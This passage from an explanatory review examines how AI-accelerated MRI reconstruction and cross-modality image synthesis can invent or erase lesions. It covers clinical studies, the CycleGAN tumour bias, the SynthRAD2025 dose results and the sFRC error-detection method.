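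It is unclear what the software was reacting to. It had learned only from full scans, and van Lohuizen and colleagues chose not to retrain it, arguing that radiologists aren't retrained for each new technique either. But a slight change in texture that a person would ignore can cause a network to make errors. To check, the researchers picked the 15 patients whose detection results had changed most and the 15 whose results had changed least, and asked a radiologist with more than eight years of experience whether the paired images were consistent. They measured agreement between the radiologist and the software with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.4 at eightfold (confidence interval 0.079 to 0.72) and 0.2 at fourfold (−0.097 to 0.5), so at fourfold they may have agreed no more than they would by chance.

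The simulation also differed from a real fast scan. The hospitals had kept only finished images, so the researchers computed artificial single-coil k-space data from them, and their U-Net had no data-consistency step. A commercial product that uses several coils and models the physics of the scan should do better. The figures are much more useful as a warning about SSIM than as an estimate of how many cancers a hospital would miss.

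### What the studies of certified products measured

In November 2025, seven radiologists published the best overview of the products hospitals can buy. They had asked vendors for any peer-reviewed studies of their certified MRI acceleration tools. The overview covered 93 studies with 12,177 patients. Of the studies, 82 were of tools that scanner manufacturers build into their own machines, and 11 were of independent software that works on finished images.

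In 94% of these studies, people rated the images' visual quality, and 90% measured the signal-to-noise or contrast-to-noise ratio over a large region. Only 29% clearly analysed small lesions, 31% did not, and for the remaining 40% the radiologists couldn't tell whether they had. Small lesions were clearly analysed in 18 of the 82 studies of manufacturers' own tools, compared with 9 of the 11 studies of independent software.

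The studies also cover the types of MRI unevenly. About half used T2-weighted images, and 88% used two-dimensional scans. The radiologists found no peer-reviewed work on several other types, including angiography and perfusion imaging. A buyer can't assume that a good result on T2-weighted knee images will hold for images of the brain's blood vessels. The studies came through the vendors, who could have left out unfavorable ones.

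A noise measurement over a large region is nearly useless for finding fabricated structure. The same radiologists show this with an experimental, commercially unavailable super-resolution network applied to a brain scan from an old 1-tesla machine. The network added a small false lesion at the border of grey and white matter. It also enlarged one fluid-filled space around a blood vessel and erased a neighbouring one. The image looked sharper than the original, and its signal-to-noise ratio over a large region could well have gone up.

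Studies that do look for small lesions produce more informative numbers. One study in the collection tested accelerated MRI on 33 patients with 94 brain metastases and reported a sensitivity of 92%. Lesions smaller than 4 mm that took up little contrast agent were the most likely to be missed. Finding another tiny metastasis changes little for a patient who already has ten, but it may change the whole treatment for a patient with none known. The study also used an unusual protocol that reduced resolution in a direction where this saves no scan time, so a better protocol might have missed fewer lesions.

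Some errors are too small for any reader to see but still affect the diagnosis. In patients with multiple sclerosis, software measured total brain volume as 0.9% lower and thalamus volume as 4% higher on AI-accelerated scans than on standard ones. A healthy brain shrinks by about 1% a year, so a patient who switched from a standard to an accelerated scan between visits could appear to have lost an additional year's worth of brain tissue.

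### Vanished metastases, and the case that errors are rare

The most worrying images in the 2025 overview come from one patient who had three scans. A standard scan with contrast agent showed probable micrometastases in the brain. They were not visible on the next scan, which used a commercial AI acceleration method, but a third scan, again a standard one, showed them still in place. The radiologists ruled out small differences in slice position and head angle as the cause.

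A doctor who had seen only the first two scans would naturally have concluded that treatment was working, because erased lesions can look like lesions that have responded to treatment. We can't determine from the three scans whether the network removed the lesions or the faster measurement failed to record them. That would have required the fast scan's measurements, or at least the image before processing.

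In another patient, a FLAIR scan (a type of MRI that darkens fluid so that white-matter damage stands out) was accelerated roughly fivefold, from 3 minutes 38 seconds to 45 seconds. Several small white-matter lesions remained in the image, but a loss of contrast, which is a different error from fabricated structure, made them so faint that a reader could overlook them.

In a third case, what looked like a fabricated tumour probably had little to do with AI. An accelerated scan of the lower spine showed patchy signal within the membrane around the nerves, and a standard scan several days later was normal. Shortening a scan changes its timing, which alters how flowing or slowly recovering fluid appears, so an older reconstruction method might well have shown the same patches.

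Despite these cases, the seven radiologists think that fabricated structure is probably rare at the twofold to fourfold acceleration of most commercial tools. They cite an experiment in which a network reconstructed brain scans at increasing acceleration factors, and disease disappeared from the images mostly at factors above 24. They note that radiologists had similar fears about compressed sensing, which is now routine. They also expect readers to catch invented lesions, because these may have an impossible shape or appear in only one slice or one type of image.

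The comparison with compressed sensing is fair, although that method's failures are easier to recognise. The experiment with very high acceleration factors is weaker support because the lesions it followed included large ones, whereas the micrometastases at issue are a few pixels wide. In Delfino and colleagues' study, a simulated brain lesion disappeared at only eightfold acceleration. Readers may catch invented lesions, but a radiologist has no reason to look twice where a lesion has vanished.

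The seven radiologists also write that hallucinations have not been reported with commercial tools under recommended protocols. But metastases vanished in their own example, which used a commercial tool, so the statement holds only if that scan departed from the recommendations. They don't give its acceleration factor. They call the rarity of these errors a hypothesis and ask how someone might design a study to test it. One of the seven holds stock or options in Subtle Medical, which sells software of this kind. Their view that the errors are probably rare is a reasonable guess from people who read such scans daily, but they haven't measured the rate.

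### New artefacts in Deep Resolve Boost

In a clinical study, Hakim and colleagues compared standard brain MRI scans with accelerated ones made using Deep Resolve Boost, a reconstruction product from Siemens Healthineers that many hospitals use. New artefacts appeared in 84.8% of the accelerated sequences (a sequence is one series of images of a given type), and existing artefacts became more pronounced in 27.3%. Anatomy was harder to make out in the hippocampus, the brainstem and the cerebellum. Iagaru and colleagues quote these results as evidence that hallucinations in MRI are not rare.

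Yet image quality matched or exceeded that of the standard scan in 95.7% of sequences. If both percentages refer to the same set of sequences, at least 80.5% had a new artefact but were rated no worse than the standard scan. Either most of the artefacts were trivial, or the quality ratings did not reflect them.

An artefact is anything in an image that doesn't correspond to the body, such as a ghost outline, streak, bright band or distortion. Radiologists have recognised most of these for decades, and all of them can occur without a neural network. An artefact counts as invented structure only if a reader could mistake it for real anatomy or disease. Lost detail in the hippocampus doesn't count, because it is blur. The 84.8% figure therefore can't be used as a hallucination rate, although Iagaru and colleagues cite it in that context.

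At least two of the artefacts seem to qualify. FLAIR images of two patients showed new abnormal signal in the temporal lobes that could have been mistaken for disease. The accelerated images looked slightly better overall than the standard ones, with less noise. Other sequences from the same examinations, including high-resolution 3D images, showed no lesion in those places. The error was discovered because the patients had been scanned with several sequences, and a shortened examination might have lacked the one that revealed it.

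Many of the remaining artefacts may have an ordinary explanation. Siemens Healthineers warns users that denoising can accentuate known artefacts because there is less noise to hide them, so a faint ghost that was always in the data can look new. The company also describes a less visible effect. With older methods, faster scanning produces patches of heavy noise where the coils separate signals poorly, and radiologists know not to trust those patches. Deep Resolve removes that noise but may blur the detail there, and radiologists no longer see the noise that would have warned them.

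Conference work from Seoul provides similar evidence. In *Research strategy for improving aliasing artifacts caused by DRB (Deep Resolve Boost)*, Song and Kim (2025) studied aliasing, in which parts of the body appear in the wrong place, on scans of the lower spine. They saw fewer of these artefacts after they changed the settings of the conventional part of the acceleration, and also when they added a coil, which suggests that much of the problem came from the measurements. This is useful in practice because a hospital can change its scan settings but can't retrain the vendor's network.

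A hospital in Bern uses the product, and its University Institute of Diagnostic and Interventional Neuroradiology rated each anatomical structure as improved, unchanged or worse compared with the standard scan. This is more useful than one grade for the whole image because it can show that a product makes the brainstem less clear even though it improves the image of most of the brain. However, the ratings don't distinguish a blurred structure from a false one.

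### Recent studies that found no loss

Other studies of the same product seem reassuring at first. In *Multidisciplinary, Clinical Assessment of Accelerated Deep-Learning MRI Protocols*, Ruff, Hauser and colleagues (2025) scanned 33 patients in the two days after brain tumour surgery. Each standard sequence, with twofold acceleration, was followed immediately by its counterpart with fourfold acceleration and Deep Resolve Boost. A neuroradiologist, a neurosurgeon, a neuro-oncologist and a radiation oncologist rated the images without being told which was which. Overall, they preferred the Deep Resolve Boost images in 91% of cases at 1.5 tesla and 97% at 3 tesla, and their confidence in the diagnosis was similar to or higher than with the standard images.

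They also looked for tumour that the surgeon had left behind. At 1.5 tesla, the neurosurgeon saw it only on the learned images in four patients, the radiation oncologist in two, the neuro-oncologist in one and the neuroradiologist in none. The only such case at 3 tesla was also the neurosurgeon's. Nobody saw tumour only on the standard images.

All eight differences went the same way, which random disagreement would rarely produce, though some of them may concern the same patient. The learned images may have revealed real tumour that noise had obscured, or they may have shown tumour that wasn't there. Ruff and colleagues had no independent evidence of where tumour remained, so their data fit both explanations. The most experienced reader of brain scans found nothing extra, but this could support either one. Another possible explanation is the type of sequence used. At 1.5 tesla, the standard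 T1-weighted images came from a different type than the accelerated ones, because the product doesn't support the older type, and this alone could change how tissue looks.

SSIM was not useful for estimating this risk. The learned images scored between 0.984 and 0.999 against the standard ones, which Ruff and colleagues call near-perfect similarity, but the readers disagreed about whether some patients still had a tumour.

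Two Japanese studies tested detection more directly. In *Super-Resolution Deep Learning Reconstruction for T2\*-Weighted Images*, Asari, Yasaka and colleagues (2025) examined 69 patients for microbleeds, which are tiny old haemorrhages in the brain. They checked apparent bleeds against a separate 3D scan, used as the reference standard, and found that super-resolution reconstruction improved detection. *Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases* (Asari, Yasaka and colleagues, 2025) found that it also helped three readers find metastases in a second group of 47 patients.

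Both studies compared super-resolution with another learned reconstruction. If both networks erased the same lesion, the comparison would show no difference. The results can help a hospital choose between two settings of a learned product, but they don't show how either setting compares with a conventional scan.

Most studies of knees do include a conventional scan. Smekens, Beirinckx and colleagues, in *Deep Learning–Enhanced Accelerated 2D TSE and 3D Superresolution Dixon TSE*, found a sixfold accelerated 3D method diagnostically comparable to the standard twofold scan, although aliasing and reconstruction artefacts remained. *Optimizing high-resolution knee MRI at 3 tesla* (2026) illustrates a difficulty with such comparisons, because its learned protocol also changed the resolution. It used the time saved by acceleration to shrink most pixels from 0.4 to 0.2 mm and most slices from 3.0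 to 2.5 mm, and the examination took 9 minutes 30 seconds instead of 10 minutes 14 seconds. This is a sensible use of the technology, and a radiologist may well see more with it. But if the learned images show an additional cartilage tear, the finer measurement may be the reason, and its benefit could also mask a few errors by the network.

Recent studies of a few dozen patients each have not detected a loss of diagnostic accuracy from learned reconstruction at the speeds hospitals normally use. This makes frequent gross errors unlikely, though studies of this size could miss a smaller loss.

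### Why there is no overall rate

Small studies can't rule out rare errors. If an error affects a fraction p of patients, the chance that a study of n patients contains no case is (1 − p)ⁿ. For an error that affects one patient in 1,000, a study of 33 patients has about a 97% chance (0.999³³) of containing no case. If a study of that size finds no errors, the true rate could still be as high as 8.7% at the usual 95% confidence level. For larger studies that find no errors, this upper limit is close to 3/n, so showing that fewer than one patient in 1,000 is affected takes about 3,000 patients without a case.

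Reading that many scans would be slow. Van Lohuizen and colleagues tried software because they estimated that one radiologist would need at least two to three weeks to read 918 prostate scans. At that rate, reading a fast and a full scan for each of 3,000 patients, or 6,000 scans, would take one reader three to five months, and most studies use several readers.

The studies of certified tools covered 12,177 patients, which would be enough to estimate the risk if every patient had been checked for false and missing lesions. Most of the studies apparently did not include this check. Pooling them would also mix different products, body parts and speeds, so the average would not represent any particular combination of these.

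Routine care produces far more scans than any study, but it can't supply the missing evidence, because the fast scan replaces the full one. Independent software leaves its input image available to the radiologist, who can check whether a suspicious spot was there before processing. Tools built into the scanner often don't give access to their input. Even when the input is available, it can't show a lesion that the fast scan never recorded. Erased lesions are discovered only if the patient happens to have another scan, as with the vanished micrometastases, or when the disease has progressed.

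There is also no agreement on what to count. Invented lesions need a rate per patient or per image without a real lesion there. Erased lesions need a rate per real lesion, which will differ between a 3 mm metastasis and a 3 cm one. Hakim and colleagues counted sequences with any new artefact. None of these figures can be converted into another, and a tool could do well on one and badly on another.

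A hospital can estimate the risk for one product and one purpose. Suppose it wants to use a tool that reconstructs scans accelerated fourfold to follow patients with brain metastases. Ratings of image quality, however many, are almost no help in estimating the risk. The relevant studies used the same product, the same sequence and no more than moderate acceleration, had a full scan or other independent evidence for each patient, and reported lesions of a few millimetres separately. If such a study included 60 metastases under 4 mm and the readers found all of them, the upper limit on the share erased would be about 5%. In practice the limit would be somewhat higher, because several of the lesions would belong to the same patient and would tend to be preserved or erased together. That risk may be acceptable in exchange for a shorter scan when a patient has many known metastases, but a hospital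 could reasonably keep the slower sequence when treatment depends on there being none.

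## Deciding when a scan may be synthesised from another kind of scan

Unlike learned reconstruction, modality synthesis doesn't start with measurements of the kind of image it produces. If a network turns a patient's MRI scan into a PET image, there are no PET measurements to compare the result with, and no equation predicts the MRI signal from a PET image. The data-consistency check is therefore usually impossible.

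The source scan may also show no trace of the disease. PET shows how tissue takes up a tracer, while MRI mostly shows structure. Xia and colleagues point out that in many conditions function changes before structure does, or without any detectable structural change. Two patients with identical MRI scans can then have different PET scans. Granstedt and colleagues treat translation between types of scan as a task with a correct output for each input, and attribute hallucinations to the network's failure to learn that mapping, but for some pairs, such as MRI and PET, there is no such mapping to learn.

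### How training can add or remove tumours

*Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* (Cohen, Luck and Honari, 2018) used brain tumours to show that the training method can make the problem worse. Its main example was CycleGAN, a GAN that learns from two unrelated collections of images, such as FLAIR scans of some patients and T1-weighted scans of others. This is convenient because few patients have had both scans under the same conditions. But the discriminator learns only what T1-weighted scans look like in general, including how often they show a tumour.

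Suppose that half of the FLAIR scans show a tumour but only 10% of the real T1-weighted scans do, and that the generator at first translates every scan correctly. Among 100 real and 100 generated images, the discriminator then receives 10 real images with tumours and 50 generated ones. An image with a tumour is real in 10 of 60 cases (17%), while an image without one is real in 90 of 140 (64%). Because a tumour now suggests that an image is generated, the generator can improve its score by removing tumours. Training stops rewarding their removal only when 10% of the generated images show one, and by then at least 40 of every 50 tumours have disappeared. If 90% of the real T1-weighted scans showed tumours, the generator would instead add one to at least 40 of every 50 tumour-free scans.

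CycleGAN has a safeguard against this. A second network, G, translates the output of the first, F, back into a FLAIR scan, and training penalises the difference from the original scan a:

|G(F(a)) − a|

The penalty resembles a data-consistency check, but G is another trained network, not the physics of a scanner. F can erase a tumour but leave a faint pattern from which G restores it, which keeps the penalty close to zero. Errors are possible even when the two collections contain equal proportions of tumours. In principle, F could remove every tumour and add one to every healthy patient's scan, and still satisfy both the discriminator and the penalty.

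Cohen, Luck and Honari took 1,700 slices of synthetic brain MRI, half of them with tumours, and set aside 300 for testing. They varied the share of training slices with tumours from 0 to 100% in 11 steps and trained three networks at each step. The first was CycleGAN, for which they varied only the share in the T1-weighted collection. The other two learned from matching pairs of scans. One was a conditional GAN, whose discriminator receives the source image together with the output, and the other was a plain network that minimised the absolute error at each pixel. The researchers then used a separate classifier to detect tumours in the translated images.

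With CycleGAN, the classifier labelled more of the test images as tumours when more of the target collection had tumours. Its labels were more stable with the conditional GAN, though that model's pixel error still varied with the training mix. The plain network was the least biased, but it failed on tumours when its training data contained none. When trained only on slices with tumours, it could still translate healthy slices, probably because every slice with a tumour also contains healthy tissue.

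The classifier was right only 80% of the time, so it can't give exact error rates. The trend is still convincing, because the tumours also visibly shrank or grew with the training mix in some images that the classifier labelled correctly throughout. The researchers called the most extreme mixes a caricature, but a milder imbalance could easily arise in practice, for example if the MRI scans came from a general hospital and the CT scans from a cancer clinic. The researchers concluded that doctors should not interpret such images directly without a way to verify them, but did not object to using them to train other software.

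### What paired scans and diffusion models changed

Developers of synthetic CT now rely mostly on paired scans. *Generating synthetic computed tomography for radiotherapy* (Rogowski, Terpstra and colleagues, 2026) reports on SynthRAD2025, an international competition in which all 25 final entries learned from pairs. Pairing removes the cause of the largest errors in the 2018 experiment, because the target images can't come from a healthier population than the source images, but it doesn't help with a disease that is missing from both.

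A smaller problem with paired scans is that patients move between them. The competition's organisers therefore warped each reference CT to fit the other scan before testing. In one of their examples, air cavities still differed between the two scans, and this mismatch caused part of the measured error.

Some researchers still work on unpaired methods because pairs are scarce. *StegoGAN* (2024) uses the hidden patterns that CycleGAN produces. The aim is to keep out target features that have no counterpart in the source, such as the place names a network may add when it turns a satellite photograph into a map.

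A diffusion model can generate several plausible PET images from one CT scan, but its output doesn't show which is correct. As with the two-pixel scanner, a network trained on absolute error leaves out the rarer disease. A perfectly trained diffusion model shows the disease in the right share of patients, but those patients are chosen at random. If the CT scans hold no trace of the disease, a patient whose synthetic PET image shows it is no more likely to have it than anyone else with a similar CT scan.

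Diffusion also brought no advantage in the competition. Three entries in each task used diffusion or flow matching, a closely related method. Their images were generally less similar to the real CT than those from convolutional networks and GANs, and the radiation doses calculated from them were less accurate. With so few entries, the difference may partly reflect how well individual teams built their models.

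### False findings in nuclear medicine

Xia and colleagues collected published examples of output that looks convincing until it is compared with the reference image. Two come from denoising, a different task from synthesis that uses similar networks. Denoising a PET scan produced false lesions, and denoising a heart SPECT scan produced a false-positive perfusion finding, an apparent blood-flow problem that the patient did not have.

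Two more examples come from attenuation correction, the adjustment for gamma rays that the body absorbs. In both, a network produced the corrected image directly from the uncorrected one, without a CT scan. One network added a false abnormality to a brain PET scan. The other overestimated the amount of tracer in a heart SPECT scan and produced a false-negative perfusion result. Poor blood flow appears as a region with too little tracer, so false signal there can hide a real defect.

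This last case fits badly with Xia and colleagues' narrow definition, which excludes erased lesions. The network added signal, which hid a defect from the cardiologist. In scans where disease appears as missing signal, a single error can both add false signal and hide disease.

Other work on the same task is more favourable. *Clinical Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* (2026) describes a GAN called DeepAC whose corrected SPECT images predicted disease significantly better, and calls it promising for removing attenuation artefacts without hiding true defects. Both findings can be true, since an average improvement doesn't rule out the correction hiding a defect in an individual patient.

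The example that could do the most harm is a brain PET image that a network generated from MRI. It showed falsely increased glucose uptake in the temporoparietal region, which Xia and colleagues say could lead to a misdiagnosis of Alzheimer disease. Alzheimer disease typically lowers uptake there, so the error would be more likely to hide the disease than to suggest it.

A newer model preserved signs of disease better because it also received cognitive test scores and Alzheimer's biomarkers, along with the patient's age and similar data. But if a poor memory score makes the synthetic PET image look more like Alzheimer's disease, a doctor who takes the image as confirmation of the memory test is counting the same evidence twice.

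These examples show what can go wrong, but not how often. The harm also depends on how the hospital uses the synthetic image.

### Synthetic CT for correcting PET

An error is easiest to contain when the synthetic image only helps to process a real scan. *Beyond CT* (2026), a review of attenuation correction for brain PET, distinguishes two approaches. A network can predict the corrected PET image directly, as in the examples above, or it can predict a CT scan, which ordinary software then uses to correct the measured PET data.

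The second approach limits the effect of an error. About 15% of gamma-ray pairs pass through 20 cm of soft tissue, so the software multiplies the count along such a line by about 7. If the synthetic CT shows 1 cm of bone where there is soft tissue, the multiplier for lines through that spot rises by about 8%. Most lines through any other part of the body miss the false bone, so the error is usually a mild, smooth change in brightness. A network that predicts the PET image directly has no such limit and can produce a false bright lesion at a single point.

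*Total-body FDG-PET/CT imaging of healthy volunteers with minimal effective dose* (2025) combined synthetic CT with a small amount of FDG, a radioactive sugar. In 47 volunteers, this lowered the radiation dose from 2.8 to about 0.45 millisieverts while maintaining the PET measurements for whole organs. This is good evidence for using the method in studies that scan healthy people repeatedly. It provides little evidence about small tumours, because the volunteers had none and an organ's average uptake would hardly change if one disappeared from the image.

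A real CT can also introduce errors. *Dual‐view scout scans with deep learning for ultra‐low dose attenuation correction* (2026) notes that breathing and movement between the CT and PET scans often cause artefacts, and that PET scanners without a CT unit can't use CT-based attenuation correction. The study's method takes two quick X-ray views and uses a network to infer the rest. This exposes the patient to a little radiation, but it gives the network some measurements of the patient's actual body.

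### Synthetic CT for radiotherapy

Radiotherapy planning needs tissue density, which CT provides and MRI does not. Treatment machines can take a cone-beam CT, a 3D X-ray scan used to position the patient, but its brightness values need correction before anyone can calculate a dose from them. A good synthetic CT would spare the patient extra CT scans and let the clinic adjust the treatment as the anatomy changes.

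SynthRAD2025 tested this with 2,362 patients from five European hospitals, whose scans covered the head and neck, the chest or the abdomen. For each test patient, the organisers planned a treatment on the real CT, recalculated the dose on the synthetic CT and compared the two. A point passes if the real CT's dose map has a point for which

√[(distance / 2 mm)² + (dose difference / 2%)²] ≤ 1

The baseline replaced the whole body with water. The table gives the average share of points that passed, with the best entry for each figure.

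| Source scan | X-rays, best entry | X-rays, all water | Protons, best entry | Protons, all water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRI | 98.9% | 78.1% | 84.6% | 59.6% |
| Cone-beam CT | 99.3% | 76.4% | 88.6% | 59.1% |

The best MRI entry's pass rate of 98.9% for X-rays is less impressive given that treating the whole body as water scores 78.1%. The entry still removed about 95% of the water model's failures for X-rays, but only about 62% for protons. Protons stop at a depth that depends on the density of everything in their path, so if the synthetic CT fills a 1 cm air pocket with tissue, the real beam goes about 1 cm deeper than the plan predicts and may reach a healthy organ. The consequences might be milder in a clinic, because clinical plans can be designed to tolerate such errors and the competition's proton plans were not.

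Image scores did not reliably predict dose accuracy. One MRI entry had less than half the brightness error of the water body, but its pass rate for protons was lower, at 55.2%. The correlation between brightness error and the X-ray pass rate was −0.50 across the MRI entries and stronger for cone-beam CT, at −0.81.

A tumour missing from a synthetic CT may do little harm here, because doctors can outline the tumour on the MRI scan and cancerous soft tissue has nearly the same density as healthy soft tissue. False bone and air are more dangerous. When the synthetic CT is made from cone-beam CT, staff can look for them by comparing it with the original planning CT, but an MRI-only clinic has no planning CT. The results therefore support synthetic CT much more strongly for X-ray treatment than for protons, and an average pass rate doesn't guarantee a safe plan for each patient.

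### Virtual contrast enhancement

Before many MRI examinations, staff inject a contrast agent containing gadolinium, which makes tumours with leaky blood vessels appear bright. *Predicting brain tumour enhancement from non-contrast MRI with artificial intelligence* (2026) lists patients for whom this may be undesirable, including children, people with kidney disease or an allergy, and those who need frequent scans. The contrast agent also deters some women from breast screening with MRI. In a Dutch trial, 13.7% of the women who declined further MRI in the second round gave reasons related to the agent, rising to 20.5% in the third.

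Virtual contrast enhancement predicts the image that a contrast injection would have produced. Heidarikahkesh, Schreiter and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Detect What Is Not Injected?*, trained a GAN to do this for breast MRI. Its inputs included diffusion-weighted images, which show how freely water moves in tissue and often reveal tumours without contrast agent. They then ran cancer-detection software, trained only on real contrast scans, on the real and synthetic versions of each examination.

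The software found 63 of 69 cancers on the real contrast images and 58 on the virtual ones. It found seven cancers only on the real images and two only on the virtual images, and missed four on both. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.18), but only nine cancers gave different results, so significance would have required a split of at least eight to one. A rough 95% confidence interval for the loss in detection runs from −1 to 16 percentage points. That range includes no loss, but also a loss of about one in six of the cancers the software would have found with real contrast.

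Even these figures come from a lenient test for both kinds of image, because any overlap between the software's outline and the tumour counted as a detection. The software also typically marked about 6 cubic centimetres of other tissue per examination. The median relative brightness of the tumours was about a third lower on the virtual images. Yet an experienced radiologist gave 62 of the 69 virtual images a quality rating of 4 or 5 out of 5.

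The unenhanced images remain available, so a radiologist can check them for a tumour that the network has removed or made fainter. But there is no good evidence so far that adding virtual contrast improves the radiologist's diagnosis. In *Virtual contrast-enhanced maximum intensity projections from high-b-value diffusion-weighted breast MRI* (2025), two radiologists were about as accurate with virtual contrast as with the unenhanced images alone, and they found fewer cancers with either than with real contrast. Two readers are too few to settle whether virtual contrast helps.

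### Synthetic PET read for diagnosis

When a doctor reads a synthetic PET image for signs of cancer, no later step limits the effect of an error in the image. Synthetic PET is still appealing because real PET is expensive, exposes patients to radiation and is unavailable in many places, whereas CT is common.

*CT-to-PET Synthesis in the Head–Neck and Thoracic Region* (2026) tested a diffusion model on 150 patients. The synthetic images showed 76% of the real lesions, or roughly 2.5 per scan, and missed about 0.8 per scan. They also showed 0.72 false lesions per scan. Where a synthetic lesion matched a real one, its volume was off by an average of 49%. The researchers advise against using the model on its own to detect lesions.

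Many tumours that take up tracer are also visible as lumps on CT, which may help explain the detection rate of 76% from CT alone. PET is most valuable for the others, such as cancer in a lymph node of normal size. CT contains the least information about these lesions, so the model probably performs worst where doctors need PET most. A useful test would report the detection rate separately for lesions that a radiologist can't identify on CT.

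The source matters less when it is also a functional scan. *Cascaded deep learning for synthesis of 18F-FDG PET from 18F-octreotide* (2026) converted scans made with one PET tracer into scans for another, and the results agreed almost perfectly with real FDG scans on the uptake of individual lesions. Here, too, the average may not reflect the important cases. Octreotide binds to receptors on certain hormone-related tumours, while FDG shows how much sugar a tumour consumes. Aggressive tumours can lose the receptors while consuming more sugar, and doctors order the FDG scan largely to find them.

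*UniPET* (Di Feola, Guarrasi et al., 2026) treats whole-body PET images generated from CT as estimates of plausible uptake, not replacements for a real scan, and suggests using them to decide who needs further imaging. In this use, a false lesion leads to an unnecessary PET scan, which shows that nothing is there. An erased lesion is more serious because the patient may never get the real scan. Clinicians could reasonably use such a system to move patients up the waiting list, but a synthetic image with no visible lesion is a poor reason to take anyone off it.

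### What the patient would otherwise have

For a patient who can't have the real scan, the fair comparison is between the synthetic image and the source scan alone. Since a network can't add information about the individual patient, a synthetic image can only make what the source contains easier to use. This helps a lot in radiotherapy, because planning software can't calculate a dose directly from an MRI scan. Virtual contrast likewise let existing detection software work without a contrast injection. A radiologist who can already read the source images well gains much less, and a convincing false image could make the diagnosis worse.

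Marking predictions on a real scan, rather than generating a new scan, could reduce this risk. The networks in the brain tumour study were trained on 11,089 MRI examinations from ten datasets to mark where tumour tissue would take up contrast agent. A radiologist can recognise a marked region as a prediction and examine the tissue beneath it. The marking can still be wrong or missing, but it doesn't replace the patient's anatomy with a picture that looks like a measurement.

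## Comparing outputs with a reference scan

More than one image can fit the data from a fast scan, and a full-quality scan of the same patient shows which is right. Few patients have both scans, but developers can make pairs by discarding part of a full scan's data and having a network restore the image from the rest. Picking out the errors that matter is difficult because a restored image differs from its reference almost everywhere, mostly because of noise and slight blur. PSNR and SSIM average a small false lesion together with all these other differences.

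### Correlating patches ring by ring

Kc and colleagues base their method, sFRC (scanning Fourier ring correlation), on two observations. First, fabricated structure that viewers miss is usually small, so they compare patches instead of whole images. Second, this structure tends to appear at middle spatial frequencies. Networks usually reproduce broad shapes correctly, and noise is so strong in the finest detail that even two full scans of the same patient differ there.

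In their main test, they shrank CT images by a factor of 4 and had a GAN restore them to full size. The comparison works as follows:

1. Cut the output and the reference into matching patches of 64 by 64 pixels. With pixels of 0.48 mm, a patch is about 31 mm wide, and one image contains 64 of them.
2. Split each patch into its spatial frequencies with a Fourier transform, and group these into rings. A ring contains stripe patterns of about the same width in every direction.
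3. For each ring, calculate the correlation between the two patches: FRC = Σ F₁F₂* / √(Σ|F₁|² × Σ|F₂|²).
4. Going from broad stripes to narrow ones, find the frequency at which the correlation drops to 0.5.
5. Flag the patch if that frequency is 0.33 cycles per millimetre or lower. A cycle is one light and one dark stripe, so these patterns repeat every 3 mm or more.

F₁ and F₂ are the Fourier components of the output and the reference at the same frequency, and the sums run over the ring. The asterisk means the complex conjugate, which makes the result depend on whether the stripes line up.

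Suppose a ring of the reference contains one pattern of strength 2, and the output contains the same pattern plus a false one of strength 4. The correlation is (2 × 2) / √(4 × 20) = 0.45, which is below the threshold. If the false pattern had a strength of 2, the correlation would be 0.71 and the output would pass despite the error. The formula treats both patches alike, so erasing a real pattern lowers the correlation as much as adding a false one. But an output that shows every pattern at half its true strength still has a correlation of 1.

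Pixels of 0.48 mm can represent patterns of up to 1.04 cycles per millimetre. The cut-off of 0.33 cycles per millimetre is about 32% of that limit, and the shrunken image should still contain detail up to 25% of it. A network can therefore pass by correctly restoring only slightly more detail than its input contained.

To choose the cut-off, Kc and colleagues consulted a medical officer and then marked false plaque-like spots, indentations and distorted small structures on five restored images. A cut-off of 0.25 missed most of the marked errors, and 0.35 caught nearly all of them. They settled on 0.33, which still found all three kinds of error. The patch size was also a compromise, because correct tissue masked small errors in patches of 96 pixels or more, while patches of 32 pixels or fewer produced too many false alarms.

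### More flags on unfamiliar images

The GAN was trained on CT images of six patients, all reconstructed with a smooth filter. Kc and colleagues tested it on 188 slices from a seventh patient, reconstructed once with a smooth filter and once with a sharp one. They also tested a more advanced network, a Wasserstein GAN, and bicubic interpolation, a standard formula that fills in missing pixels from their neighbours and requires no training.

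| Method | Test images | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | Patches flagged, of 12,032 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicubic interpolation | Smooth | 33.85 | 0.904 | about 4,430 (36.8%) |
| GAN | Smooth | 36.74 | 0.945 | 451 (3.7%) |
| Wasserstein GAN | Smooth | 39.93 | 0.970 | 502 (4.2%) |
| Bicubic interpolation | Sharp | 32.86 | 0.818 | about 4,690 (39.0%) |
| GAN | Sharp | 33.72 | 0.860 | 787 (6.5%) |
| Wasserstein GAN | Sharp | 36.05 | 0.878 | 901 (7.5%) |

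The GAN had about 75% more flags on the sharp images (787) than on the smooth ones (451). Both versions show the same patient, so differences in anatomy can't explain the increase. Sharp images contain more detail and are harder to restore, but interpolation, which doesn't depend on training data, had only 6% more flags on them. Most of the GAN's increase therefore probably comes from the mismatch with its training images.

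The Wasserstein GAN had better PSNR and SSIM than the first GAN on both versions, but sFRC raised 11 to 14% more flags on its outputs. The Wasserstein GAN may have fabricated more structure, or sFRC may have raised more false alarms. Kc and colleagues consider both explanations possible, and an additional flag in one of their examples looks like a false alarm.

Some of the errors were serious. The first GAN turned a single loop of bowel into two, and elsewhere it showed fat as air. Radiologists look for even small amounts of air in unexpected places, so the second error could mislead them.

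For MRI, Kc and colleagues used four children's brain images at threefold acceleration and the U-Net that Bhadra and colleagues had trained on adults. They chose patches of 48 by 48 pixels, a correlation threshold of 0.75 and a cut-off of 0.16 cycles per pixel so that, on a fifth image, the method's flags overlapped with Bhadra and colleagues' hallucination maps. Without the network, the method flagged 2 of 196 patches on the full scan, 22 with half the data and 60 with a third of the data. With the U-Net, the 60 fell to 43. The U-Net's images looked good, and their PSNR was only 2.4 dB below the full scan's, but by this count they were less faithful than an unprocessed scan with half the data.

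Total variation, the classical penalty, did as well as the U-Net, with 42 flags. This is consistent with the missing measurements causing most of the errors, though four images are too few to compare the methods precisely.

### What a flag is worth

sFRC flagged more than a third of the patches in interpolated images, even though interpolation can't copy a plaque from other patients' scans. It also flagged most of a CT image to which Kc and colleagues had added ordinary blur, noise or distortion. The rate therefore includes lost and scrambled detail of any kind, much of which a reader would recognise, so a rate of 6.5% doesn't mean that 6.5% of patches contain fabricated structure. The method is most useful for comparing images that already look good.

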